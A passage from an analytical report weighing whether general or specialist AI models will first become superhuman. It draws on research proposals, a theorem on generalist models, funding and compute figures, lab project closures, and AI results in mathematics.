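Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose what they call domain-specific superintelligence. Instead of one giant model, they want many small language models, each better than people in its own field. Their plan has roughly four steps:

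1. Developers write down a field's concepts and rules explicitly, for example as formal logic or as a knowledge graph (a network of facts and the relations between them).
2. They generate practice problems from this structure, which also lets them check the answers.
3. They train a small model on the problems.
4. A light general-purpose model divides each user's request among the specialists and combines their answers.

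A question about a new drug might go partly to a legal model and partly to a biochemistry model. Only the relevant models would run, so Belova and colleagues expect this to use orders of magnitude less energy per question. They stress that AI's energy burden has shifted from training models to using them, especially since reasoning models began doing much more computing for each answer. In effect, they aim to get the most domain performance for each unit of energy and money.

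They also think general models are the wrong place to look for deep reasoning. In their account, today's language models reason deeply only in areas such as mathematics and programming, which already have rigorous formal structures. Text from the open web rarely supplies such structure for other fields. Universities and companies have better material, but companies keep much of theirs private.

The plan makes sense as a way to cut electricity costs, but the more efficient system won't necessarily be the first to become superhuman. A small model might reach 95% of the best expert's performance at a hundredth of the general model's cost, while the general model surpasses the expert.

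The small models' ability would also probably not come from their narrowness. Belova and colleagues say that a small model trained only on excellent domain text tends to learn the facts and vocabulary without learning to reason deeply. The practice problems are supposed to teach that reasoning, but a large laboratory could add the same problems to a general model's training. The laboratory would still need the underlying knowledge, so the specialist's advantage may again depend on who holds the data.

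### When a generalist matches every specialist

The case for breadth also has a theorem to support it. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) asks which situations a language model must tell apart to predict text as well as possible.

Suppose bridge inspectors' reports describe two equally common kinds of crack, one from metal fatigue and one from corrosion, and always name the cause at the end. A model that can use the description to tell the two apart will predict the final word with certainty. A model that treats them as the same will give each word a 50% chance, which adds one bit to its loss on each report. Dalla Riva proves that the lowest loss a model can achieve is the unavoidable uncertainty in the text plus a penalty for merging situations in this way. The penalty is zero only if the model keeps apart every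 pair of situations after which its training text continues differently.

The generalist theorem follows from this. If a model trained on an equal mixture of several tasks has no penalty on the mixture, it has none on any single task, because a mistake on any of them would raise the total. A generalist that reaches the optimum therefore matches the specialist on each task. It also beats a specialist on any mixture of work that requires a distinction the specialist never learned.

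At the optimum, the general model only ties with the specialist on the specialist's own task, and the theorem doesn't establish which model reaches the optimum first. Reaching it also doesn't guarantee superhuman performance, since a model that predicted inspectors' reports perfectly would also predict their mistakes. Dalla Riva adds that some important differences, such as whether a proof is valid, may have only a weak effect on the next word, so ordinary text prediction does little to teach them. Later training on tasks that depend on these differences can help.

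The theorem also depends on the generalist actually reaching the optimum, and several things can prevent that.

If a model lacks the capacity to keep all the necessary distinctions, some penalty always remains. To show which distinctions would go first, Dalla Riva adds a deduction for complexity, so that a distinction survives only if it improves prediction by more than the deduction. This is a simplified stand-in for real training, but it shows why rare domains are at risk. If bridge reports make up 1% of a general model's training text, and the difference between the cracks matters nowhere else, learning it is worth only a hundredth as much to that model as to one trained solely on bridge reports. The specialist would therefore keep the distinction under a deduction up to 100 times larger than the general model could.

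Dalla Riva also calculates how many examples would be enough to guarantee that a model finds all the distinctions. All else being equal, the number rises with the inverse square of the smallest penalty for missing one. If the difference between the cracks has the smallest penalty in the mixture, and the mixture makes that penalty 100 times smaller, the guarantee takes 10,000 times as many examples. The bound is very cautious and Dalla Riva regards it as mainly conceptual, so a real model might need far fewer.

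The same guarantee holds only if training ends within that smallest penalty of the optimum. A laboratory that stops training when its model is good on average may stop before the model has learned what the bridge inspectors need.

A model may learn a distinction but fail to use it in an answer, although letting it write out intermediate steps can help. Prompting can't supply a distinction that the model never learned. Fine-tuning for one task can, but the theorem doesn't cover the resulting hybrids because they have different settings for different tasks.

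Dalla Riva tested parts of the theory on very small language models. One experiment used code in Lisp, a language full of brackets, and varied the share of training code that kept its brackets. It tested whether a model predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with its brackets shuffled. With no bracketed code in training, the score was −0.002, essentially no ability. With 10% it was 0.46, and with 100% it was 0.78. A tenth of the relevant material produced more than half of the effect, which is encouraging for general models, though one skill in a tiny model is weak evidence about commercial ones.

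In another experiment on how far such learning extends, models trained on English, French and German were worse at predicting Italian and Finnish, and worse still at predicting the Voynich manuscript, a text in an undeciphered script.

Dalla Riva's theorem and the argument from negative transfer are compatible because they describe different circumstances. In Dalla Riva's framework, adding tasks to the mixture can create new distinctions and never removes old ones, so a model at the optimum loses nothing by being broad. Negative transfer happens when a model falls short of the optimum because it is too small, has seen too little data or hasn't trained for long enough. Real models always fall short, so the useful question is how far a general model is from the optimum in a given field, and whether a specialist gets closer.

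### What both sides' arguments depend on

**Shared structure between domains.** In the spending example, the result depended on whether t was above or below 4%. Two fields share structure when the same facts or ways of reasoning help in both, as statistics does in medicine and insurance. If the fields share no structure, a general model is in effect a set of separate systems, and its breadth adds nothing to its ability. Developers can test for shared structure by training one model on data from both fields and another on data from the first alone, then comparing them on the first field.

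A general model needs data in a form it can read. Language models absorbed so much of what people know because people had written it down. They can also use other forms of data. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that developers can adapt a language model to images without enormous difficulty. But the laboratory has to get the data, and somebody has to convert it. In the railway example, neither can happen until the railways decide to share their vibration recordings.

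A model with ample capacity can keep a distinction that only bridge inspectors care about, but a model with too little will tend to lose whatever matters least across all its customers' work, so its performance in small fields will suffer first.

Capacity is the easiest of these conditions to buy, since a laboratory can train a larger model, although each use will then usually cost more. A laboratory can sometimes buy data too, but it can't buy shared structure, which depends on the fields themselves.

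## Where the money goes, and what each kind of model costs to train

Investors have put far more money into general models than into specialist systems, and two laboratories have received most of it. Venture funding (investment in private, mostly young companies in return for shares) reached $698.3 billion worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to CB Insights figures reported in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). OpenAI raised $132 billion of this and Anthropic raised $95 billion. Together they received about a third of all venture funding and 46% of the $495.5 billion that went to AI companies.

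The quarterly figures add up to roughly that AI total. CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026), a July newsletter, puts AI funding at $237.6 billion in the first quarter and $149.5 billion in the second. With the $103.3 billion that Kommersant reports for the third quarter, the sum is $490.4 billion, about 1% less than the nine-month figure.

Most AI companies raise very little by comparison. In the second quarter, rounds of $100 million or more made up 6% of AI deals but brought in 89% of the money. Across all industries, the median deal in the first nine months was $3.4 million.

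Funding is even more concentrated in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Their share was much smaller in 2025, when the top five companies, including both laboratories, raised nearly $60 billion of a US total of $320 billion, or just under a fifth, according to the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026).

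Anthropic's prospectus for its planned IPO helps explain the appeal of general models. The company valued the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025 at $40 trillion and, as Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* describes, effectively presented that sum as its potential market. That would be about a third of the world's economic output. The figure is very generous, since no company will collect the whole value of the work it helps with, but no specialist could plausibly claim a market close to that size.

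The two laboratories' share was much smaller in the third quarter. OpenAI raised $10 billion, more than any other company, but that was only about 5% of the quarter's total. The accounting firm KPMG found that AI investment had spread from models to computing power, data centres, chips and energy, according to UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源*. Some of that money supports general models indirectly, because the laboratories are among the largest customers for chips and data centres.

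### Why the totals disagree

CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) puts worldwide venture funding at $286 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Crunchbase, another data company, counted $300 billion, according to Digital Applied (2026), and KPMG (2026) counted $330.9 billion. In the third quarter, CB Insights had the highest count at $187.2 billion, compared with KPMG's $170.9 billion and Crunchbase's $159 billion. The National Law Review reports a nine-month Crunchbase total of $679 billion, which is within 3% of CB Insights' figure for the same period.

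Funding totals depend heavily on which rounds a firm counts. Start-ups usually raise a "seed" round first and then rounds named by letter, beginning with Series A. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) gives $187.25 billion for American rounds from seed to Series E in the first nine months of 2026. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives $515.8 billion for all American deals over the same period. The narrower count leaves out Anthropic's February round, which was a Series G.

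Firms also differ over what counts as a start-up. CB Insights' list of the largest European fundraisers in the third quarter includes Liverpool Football Club, which raised $2.2 billion.

Promised money also makes the totals hard to compare. PitchBook's American total for the first half of the year was $412.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), so a 60% share would be at least $248 billion, which is more in six months than CB Insights attributes to the same two laboratories in nine. PitchBook may have included money promised but not yet paid. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Anthropic's February round included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had committed the previous November, so data providers may also have to choose which date to give a deal.

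Even the total raised by one company is uncertain. PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's venture funding to the end of June at $124.3 billion, while Anthropic put all the capital it had raised by the same date at $141.1 billion. The laboratories' share could therefore be off by several percentage points, but a few very large rounds dominate in all these counts.

### General laboratories and specialist companies

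The table compares some of the largest fundraisers among general laboratories with specialist companies from four fields. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Helsing come from Kommersant, xAI's from KPMG and Moonshot AI's from UDN. Waymo's is calculated by subtracting the other three rounds, about $172 billion, from the $188 billion that Digital Applied reports for the four largest rounds of the first quarter. The figures for Isomorphic Labs and Ricursive Intelligence come from the companies' own announcements.

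| Company | What it builds | Raised ($ billion) | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General models | 132 | January–September 2026 |
| Anthropic | General models | 95 | January–September 2026 |
| xAI | General models | 20 | First quarter of 2026 |
| Mistral | General models | 3.5 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | General models | 3.5 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Waymo | Self-driving cars | about 16 | First quarter of 2026 |
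| Helsing | Military systems | 1.8 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | 0.6 | March 2025 |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Chip design | 0.3 | January 2026 |

Waymo raised several times as much as Mistral or Moonshot AI, and nearly as much as xAI did in the same quarter. Although driving is a single domain, people and companies pay for so much of it that a specialist can justify a very large fixed cost. OpenAI raised between 70 and 400 times as much as each of the other specialists in the table.

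These smaller amounts can still be large for the work they fund. Ricursive's $300 million is about 0.06% of what AI companies raised in the first nine months of 2026, but it may be enough to build a superhuman chip designer, depending on the cost.

Investors still fund specialists. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) describes a market split between very large funding rounds for a few laboratories and early-stage investment in companies that specialise in fields such as law, healthcare and programming. Companies in between have struggled. Of the ten best-funded generative AI companies at the start of 2024, three have since gone bankrupt, lost most of their substance or had their staff hired away by a larger company.

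S&P Global includes Anysphere among its examples of successful specialists. The company's valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion during 2025. Its programming assistant, Cursor, has relied heavily on general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so this report classes Anysphere as a hybrid. Some of the money invested in it becomes revenue for those laboratories, so venture data can't show exactly how much funding goes to specialist AI.

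The data also leave out specialist models that companies, charities and governments pay for themselves. Google DeepMind built the weather models GraphCast and GenCast out of its research budget. The non-profit Arc Institute developed Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, with Nvidia and several universities. None of these projects needed venture funding, so fundraising totals understate how much is spent on biology and weather models.

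### What capital spending pays for

The large technology companies spend even more on AI than venture investors do, mostly on chips and data centres. As of late October, four of them expected their capital spending to total $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026): $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

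Some of them are now spending more than their businesses bring in. Amazon, Google and Meta together had negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres that xAI uses, planned a further $88.1 billion of investment for 2026.

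Only part of this money goes towards training general models. The companies use the same data centres to answer users' questions, run search engines, choose advertisements and rent computing power to cloud customers by the hour. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter. Cloud customers also include companies that rent a few dozen chips for a specialist model, such as one that forecasts the weather. The companies that own the data centres don't break down their spending by use.

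Adding capital spending to venture funding can also count the same dollar twice. If Amazon invests a dollar in Anthropic, Anthropic might spend it on Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon might then use it to buy chips. That dollar would count as venture funding, cloud revenue and capital spending, but it would buy only one dollar's worth of chips. S&P Global finds that such circular deals have become increasingly common.

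Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects about half of the cost to fall before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The agreements include $111 billion for Google's cloud and $110 billion for Amazon's, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, gives a *New York Times* tally of $807 billion and cautions that some agreements are conditional and the company may spend less.

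By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Customers' payments had covered nearly all the costs that investors' money had not. The amount a laboratory has raised can therefore greatly overstate what its existing models cost, and is better evidence of what it will be able to spend on the next ones.

### What the laboratories earn, and how much comes from programming

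Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to its prospectus and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. By October 31 its revenue run rate was about $81 billion. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it is higher than actual annual revenue when a company is growing quickly.

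PYMNTS puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported almost $70 billion on September 29. Nobody has audited OpenAI's or Anthropic's run rate, and companies can calculate it differently. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

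Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. One would expect this fall if the company was spreading a large fixed cost over many more customers. But the figure combines training with inference, so more efficient models or higher prices could also explain some of the fall.

Neither laboratory publishes the share of its revenue that comes from programming. The closest figure is for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code had a run rate of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18% of the company's total of $14 billion. Programming's true share was probably much higher, because software companies also pay for Claude directly and programmers use it through products such as Cursor.

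Other details in the prospectus also suggest that a company selling one model for every kind of work may depend heavily on a single trade, which gives it more reason to concentrate on programming. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter of the total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that business users who don't write code bring in an average of less than $75 a month each.

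### How much computing each kind of model needs

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Newer frontier models may well have used more, but their developers rarely publish the figure.

Published details of two large biology models make a comparison possible. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, was trained on 2.8 billion proteins and took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest version of Evo 2, from 2025, took about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

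For its weather models, Google DeepMind gave the hardware and the time. GraphCast (2023) trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, and GenCast (2024) trained for five days on 32 chips of the next generation. A TPU v4 can perform at most 2.75 × 10^14 operations a second, and four weeks is about 2.4 million seconds, so GraphCast's training took at most

32 × 2.75 × 10^14 × 2.4 × 10^6 ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

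The same calculation for GenCast gives at most 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming it used the faster of the two TPU v5 designs. Chips never run at full speed throughout training, so the actual figures are lower.

| Model | Domain | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | General | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | General | 2.1 × 10^25 | 24 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.3 × 10^24 | about 220 |
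| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 470 |
| GraphCast | Weather | at most 2.1 × 10^22 | at least 23,000 |
| GenCast | Weather | at most 6.3 × 10^21 | at least 79,000 |

Even GPT-4, now an old model, used about 9 times as much compute as Evo 2, 20 times as much as ESM3 and at least 1,000 times as much as GraphCast. The estimate for Grok 4 is rough because xAI hasn't published the number, but an error of a factor of two or three would make little difference to a ratio of 23,000.

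The gap in dollars is just as wide. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at roughly $490 million. At the same price per operation, ESM3 would have cost about $1 million and Evo 2 a little over $2 million, though a smaller buyer would probably pay more. At $4 an hour per chip, close to Google's list price, GraphCast's training run would cost less than $90,000 and GenCast's less than $20,000. In early 2026, Anthropic took less than three minutes, on average, to spend as much on computing as GraphCast's run would cost.

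These are the costs of the final training run only. Developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and these can cost much more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development, most of which went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of models it sold. GraphCast also depended on decades of weather records that public agencies had already paid to assemble.

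### When a bigger budget helps

If a specialist model is cheap to train, a richer rival gains little from its extra money. A weather company with $9 million to spend on computing could pay for GraphCast's final training run at least 100 times, which is enough to test many new designs and correct mistakes. A laboratory with 1,000 times the budget could do 100,000 such runs, but its researchers would run out of good ideas to test long before that. Google trained GraphCast on 32 chips and could easily have used more, so the supply of chips probably didn't limit the model.

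Grok 4's training on text, images and practice problems may transfer very little to weather forecasting. To match GraphCast, xAI would do better to spend another $90,000 on weather data than another $490 million on a larger Grok.

In biology a large budget might matter more. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 in three sizes, and the largest did best, so an even larger version might do better. At Grok 4's price per operation, training a model with 100 times ESM3's compute would cost about $100 million. That would be a serious obstacle for most biology companies, but Anthropic spends about that much on computing every two days.

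However, the money that the funding claim describes can pay for either kind of system. A laboratory that spent $100 million on proteins would have built a specialist, or a hybrid if it started from its general model. The result would count against the claim that general models reach superhuman ability first, even though the laboratory's wealth would have come from selling general models.

Cheap specialists also don't work in fields where they would need most of what a general model has learned. A request to change a company's payment software may be vague, refer to an accounting rule and leave out half the requirements. To respond well, a system needs to handle ordinary language and have some knowledge of business as well as code. Its developer would have to pay for much of the same broad training or build on someone else's model. A laboratory's larger budget is an advantage in these fields,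 and customers in them already pay it a great deal.

Training costs therefore suggest different answers for different fields. Weather models need so little computing that cost can hardly determine whether a general or specialist model reaches superhuman ability first. Protein models need enough that it might. In programming, a specialist trained from scratch would probably be at a serious disadvantage.

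### How quickly open models catch up

A laboratory's return on spending on frontier models depends on how long its lead lasts. The cheapest imitations are often open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run and modify the models.

In late 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Benchmarks may understate the lag, though, since a model can match another on published tests and still be less reliable in long or unusual work.

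A laboratory's profits depend heavily on which of these estimates is right. Suppose a new model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $400 million a month more than it would if an equally good open model existed. The laboratory needs a five-month lead to recover its costs. A three-month lead brings in $1.2 billion, for a loss of $800 million, while a one-year lead brings in $4.8 billion, for a profit of $2.8 billion. A real laboratory could survive a shorter lead than this example implies, because changing suppliers takes effort and some customers would stay after the lead had gone.

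Laboratories also help their imitators unintentionally. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On revenue of $33 billion in nine months, that would be around $2 billion. These customers probably include other AI developers who train competing models on Claude's answers.

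In mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful and cheaper open-weight model. An Axios article described it as the first major challenge to the belief that investing in the leading laboratories would bring easy returns. Its writer had given a similar warning in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model, and acknowledged in the new article that OpenAI and Anthropic had greatly increased their revenue since then.

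Anthropic's recent results fit both views. In the third quarter it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing and had an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to PYMNTS, so imitation hadn't stopped it from covering its costs. But its revenue growth had slowed to 45% over the quarter. Anthropic also wrote in its prospectus that its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5 did. An 11% margin leaves limited room for a price war, especially since Anthropic has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

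If open models stay close behind frontier models, investors may become less willing to pay for the next frontier model. S&P Global already sees price pressure on general models pushing money towards companies with narrower products that are harder to copy. Those companies could also build on open models.

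## What the leading laboratories chose to build

The largest AI companies can afford to build specialist systems as well as general models, and several have done so. Which projects they later kept or closed is evidence of where they expected a return. This evidence is hard to interpret, because a company may end a project that has failed, succeeded, or earned too little.

### Meta's protein team

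Meta had about a dozen scientists training language models on proteins instead of text. In late 2022 they introduced ESMFold, which predicted protein structures 60 times as fast as AlphaFold but less accurately, according to The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead*. Meta closed the team in 2023. Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, dates the closure to August, while The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the layoffs in the spring.

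The team's leader, Alexander Rives, told Goldman that the decision hadn't surprised him much. "Meta is not a biotechnology company," he said. Meta could put a better language model into Facebook and WhatsApp, but it had no product that needed a better protein model. The market for protein models may be large, but Meta would have earned little from it.

Rives and several colleagues then founded EvolutionaryScale, which built ESM3. The company raised more than $142 million in its first funding round, from investors including Amazon and Nvidia's venture arm. Rives said the round was that large because of the computing power such models need, and that a new company was a better place than Meta to make them larger.

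The team moved again in November 2025, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction* (2025). It joined Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In Biohub's announcement, Zuckerberg said he and Chan thought accelerating science was the most positive impact they could make. In June 2026 Biohub released new open-source models, including ESMFold2. Researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that stick to five targets in cancer and immunology, and laboratory tests confirmed the designs, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026).

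Meta dropped the work, and Zuckerberg's charity later took it up. Meta's decision supports the funding claim, since a company that sells to billions of people saw little reason to pay for a specialist protein model. It is much weaker support for the arrival claim, because the scientists found other money and kept going, and the main loss to the field may have been the time they spent moving.

### What OpenAI stopped building

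OpenAI's early successes included OpenAI Five, a specialist system that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. In April 2019 it beat the world champions in two straight games, and OpenAI retired it from competition that same month (OpenAI, 2019).

OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months. Its training used 800 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, at least three times as much as GraphCast's. It was superhuman only at a restricted version of the game with 17 heroes. When OpenAI tried training it with up to 25 heroes, it reached roughly the 95th percentile of players using those heroes but improved too slowly to reach professional level before the match.

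OpenAI chose the game Dota as a testbed for general-purpose AI and never meant to sell a Dota player. Its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro* that the learning code "doesn't know it's meant for Dota." The researchers had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms but found that they mostly needed scale. The main change between losing to professionals in 2018 and winning in 2019 was eight times as much training compute. Although this finding came from a specialist system, the researchers could apply it to general models.

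The company's robotics project ended for a different reason. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robotic hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube, succeeding in about 20% to 60% of attempts. The company decided to stop robotics research in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, later explained that robots lacked data, while other fields had plenty. VentureBeat reported his estimate that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge body of general material, gave "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'".

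Zaremba's number was a figure of speech, but he was directly describing the choice between general and specialist spending. He also said that a robotics company would probably have continued the work, and that he still believed in the team's approach. OpenAI wanted AGI, and robotics was a slow route to it. The closure is therefore good evidence of what helped OpenAI towards AGI, but poor evidence of which kind of system will first handle objects better than people do.

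OpenAI made further cuts in 2026, announcing in March that it would close Sora, its video-generation app. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on programming and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Sora reportedly cost about $1 million a day in computing (Quartz, 2026), or $365 million a year, which is less than 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. But Sora was unprofitable, exposed the company to copyright disputes, and used chips that programmers would have paid to use.

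OpenAI for Science, which built AI tools for researchers, stopped being a separate group in April. Its head, Kevin Weil, left on the same day as the head of Sora (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company*, 2026). The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* describes the group as dismantled, while an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that its work would move into the model, product and infrastructure teams. Its main tool, Prism, went to the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming product.

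The spokesperson's version looks better in hindsight. OpenAI cut its separate science group but kept working on science, and its most striking scientific results came after the reorganisation, from a general model. However, Bill Peebles, the departing head of Sora, argued that research like his needs protection from a company's main product priorities. If he is right, a laboratory that moves everyone onto its general model may keep improving that model but stop finding the occasional idea that doesn't fit it.

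### Google DeepMind's mixed portfolio

Google DeepMind continued its specialist science work alongside Gemini for longer than its rivals did. While competing with OpenAI, it released AlphaFold 3, trained weather models that led to its WeatherNext forecasts, and used AlphaChip to lay out Google's own processors.

Part of the explanation is that Google's parent company, Alphabet, could easily afford it, since weather models such as GraphCast cost little to train. Google can also use many of the results itself, because it forecasts weather for its users and designs chips for its data centres. Meta had no such use for proteins. Google DeepMind created a separate drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, for its own protein research.

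Prestige mattered too. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Hassabis made AlphaFold widely available for free, which reportedly caused friction within Google because it brought in little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* describes him as having long put research before profits. A founder's preferences may therefore explain some of the laboratory's choice of projects.

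That arrangement changed in the summer of 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. Some members had moved to other Google projects or to Isomorphic, and Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. On August 5, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who oversees Gemini's development, succeeded him as head of the laboratory, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). At the time, Google's flagship Gemini model was late, and investors feared that the company was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

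The specialist work may have ended because it was complete, rather than because of commercial pressure. A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won in 2020, thought the team had finished. DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had passed it. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same.

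Both explanations could be partly true, and they affect the order of arrival in a similar way, because even a rich and patient laboratory may fund a specialist model only until it wins a famous contest. Moult lists several remaining problems, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work and how molecules bind to them. Other groups now have to do much of that work, though they can build on AlphaFold's published methods. Whether Google DeepMind starts new specialist projects under Kavukcuoglu will be a better sign of its intentions.

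### How general models overtook specialists in mathematics

Google DeepMind also built the best-known specialists in mathematics, and its own general model overtook them within a year.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and it learned by trial and error, much as AlphaZero had learned chess. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. The company announced that together they had earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Both systems also relied partly on language models, including versions of Gemini,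 so they were already somewhat of a mix of specialist and general methods.

A year later, a version of Gemini called Deep Think earned 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems in ordinary English and answered within the contest's time limit. Deep Think had received extra training and material on mathematics, but it was still a version of the model that Google sells for general use. OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had also scored 35.

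Other research groups were changing methods too, according to one contributor to a July 2025 discussion on the Lean community forum (Lean community, 2025). They had been generating large numbers of formal problems and training systems to search for proofs, as AlphaZero searched for moves. Now they were teaching language models to write Lean.

Olympiad problems have known answers, and the best students can solve all of them, so neither medal showed that a system was superhuman. The results of 2026 were stronger evidence. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

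By then OpenAI was also trying its models on unsolved problems. In May it shared a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results from an early version of Astra. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, at the prices it charged for another of its models.

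In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI claims that a fluid moving smoothly at first can develop a point where the equations fail. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the argument and 17 more to write it in Lean and check it.

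On October 6 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts from the same unnamed and unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even if every manuscript settled a different problem, OpenAI published nothing on more than four-fifths of the problems it posed.

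### What mathematicians have been able to check

OpenAI's earlier record was a reason for caution. In October 2025 Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of a list of such problems didn't know about. Experts also criticised the ten results of August 2026, telling Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

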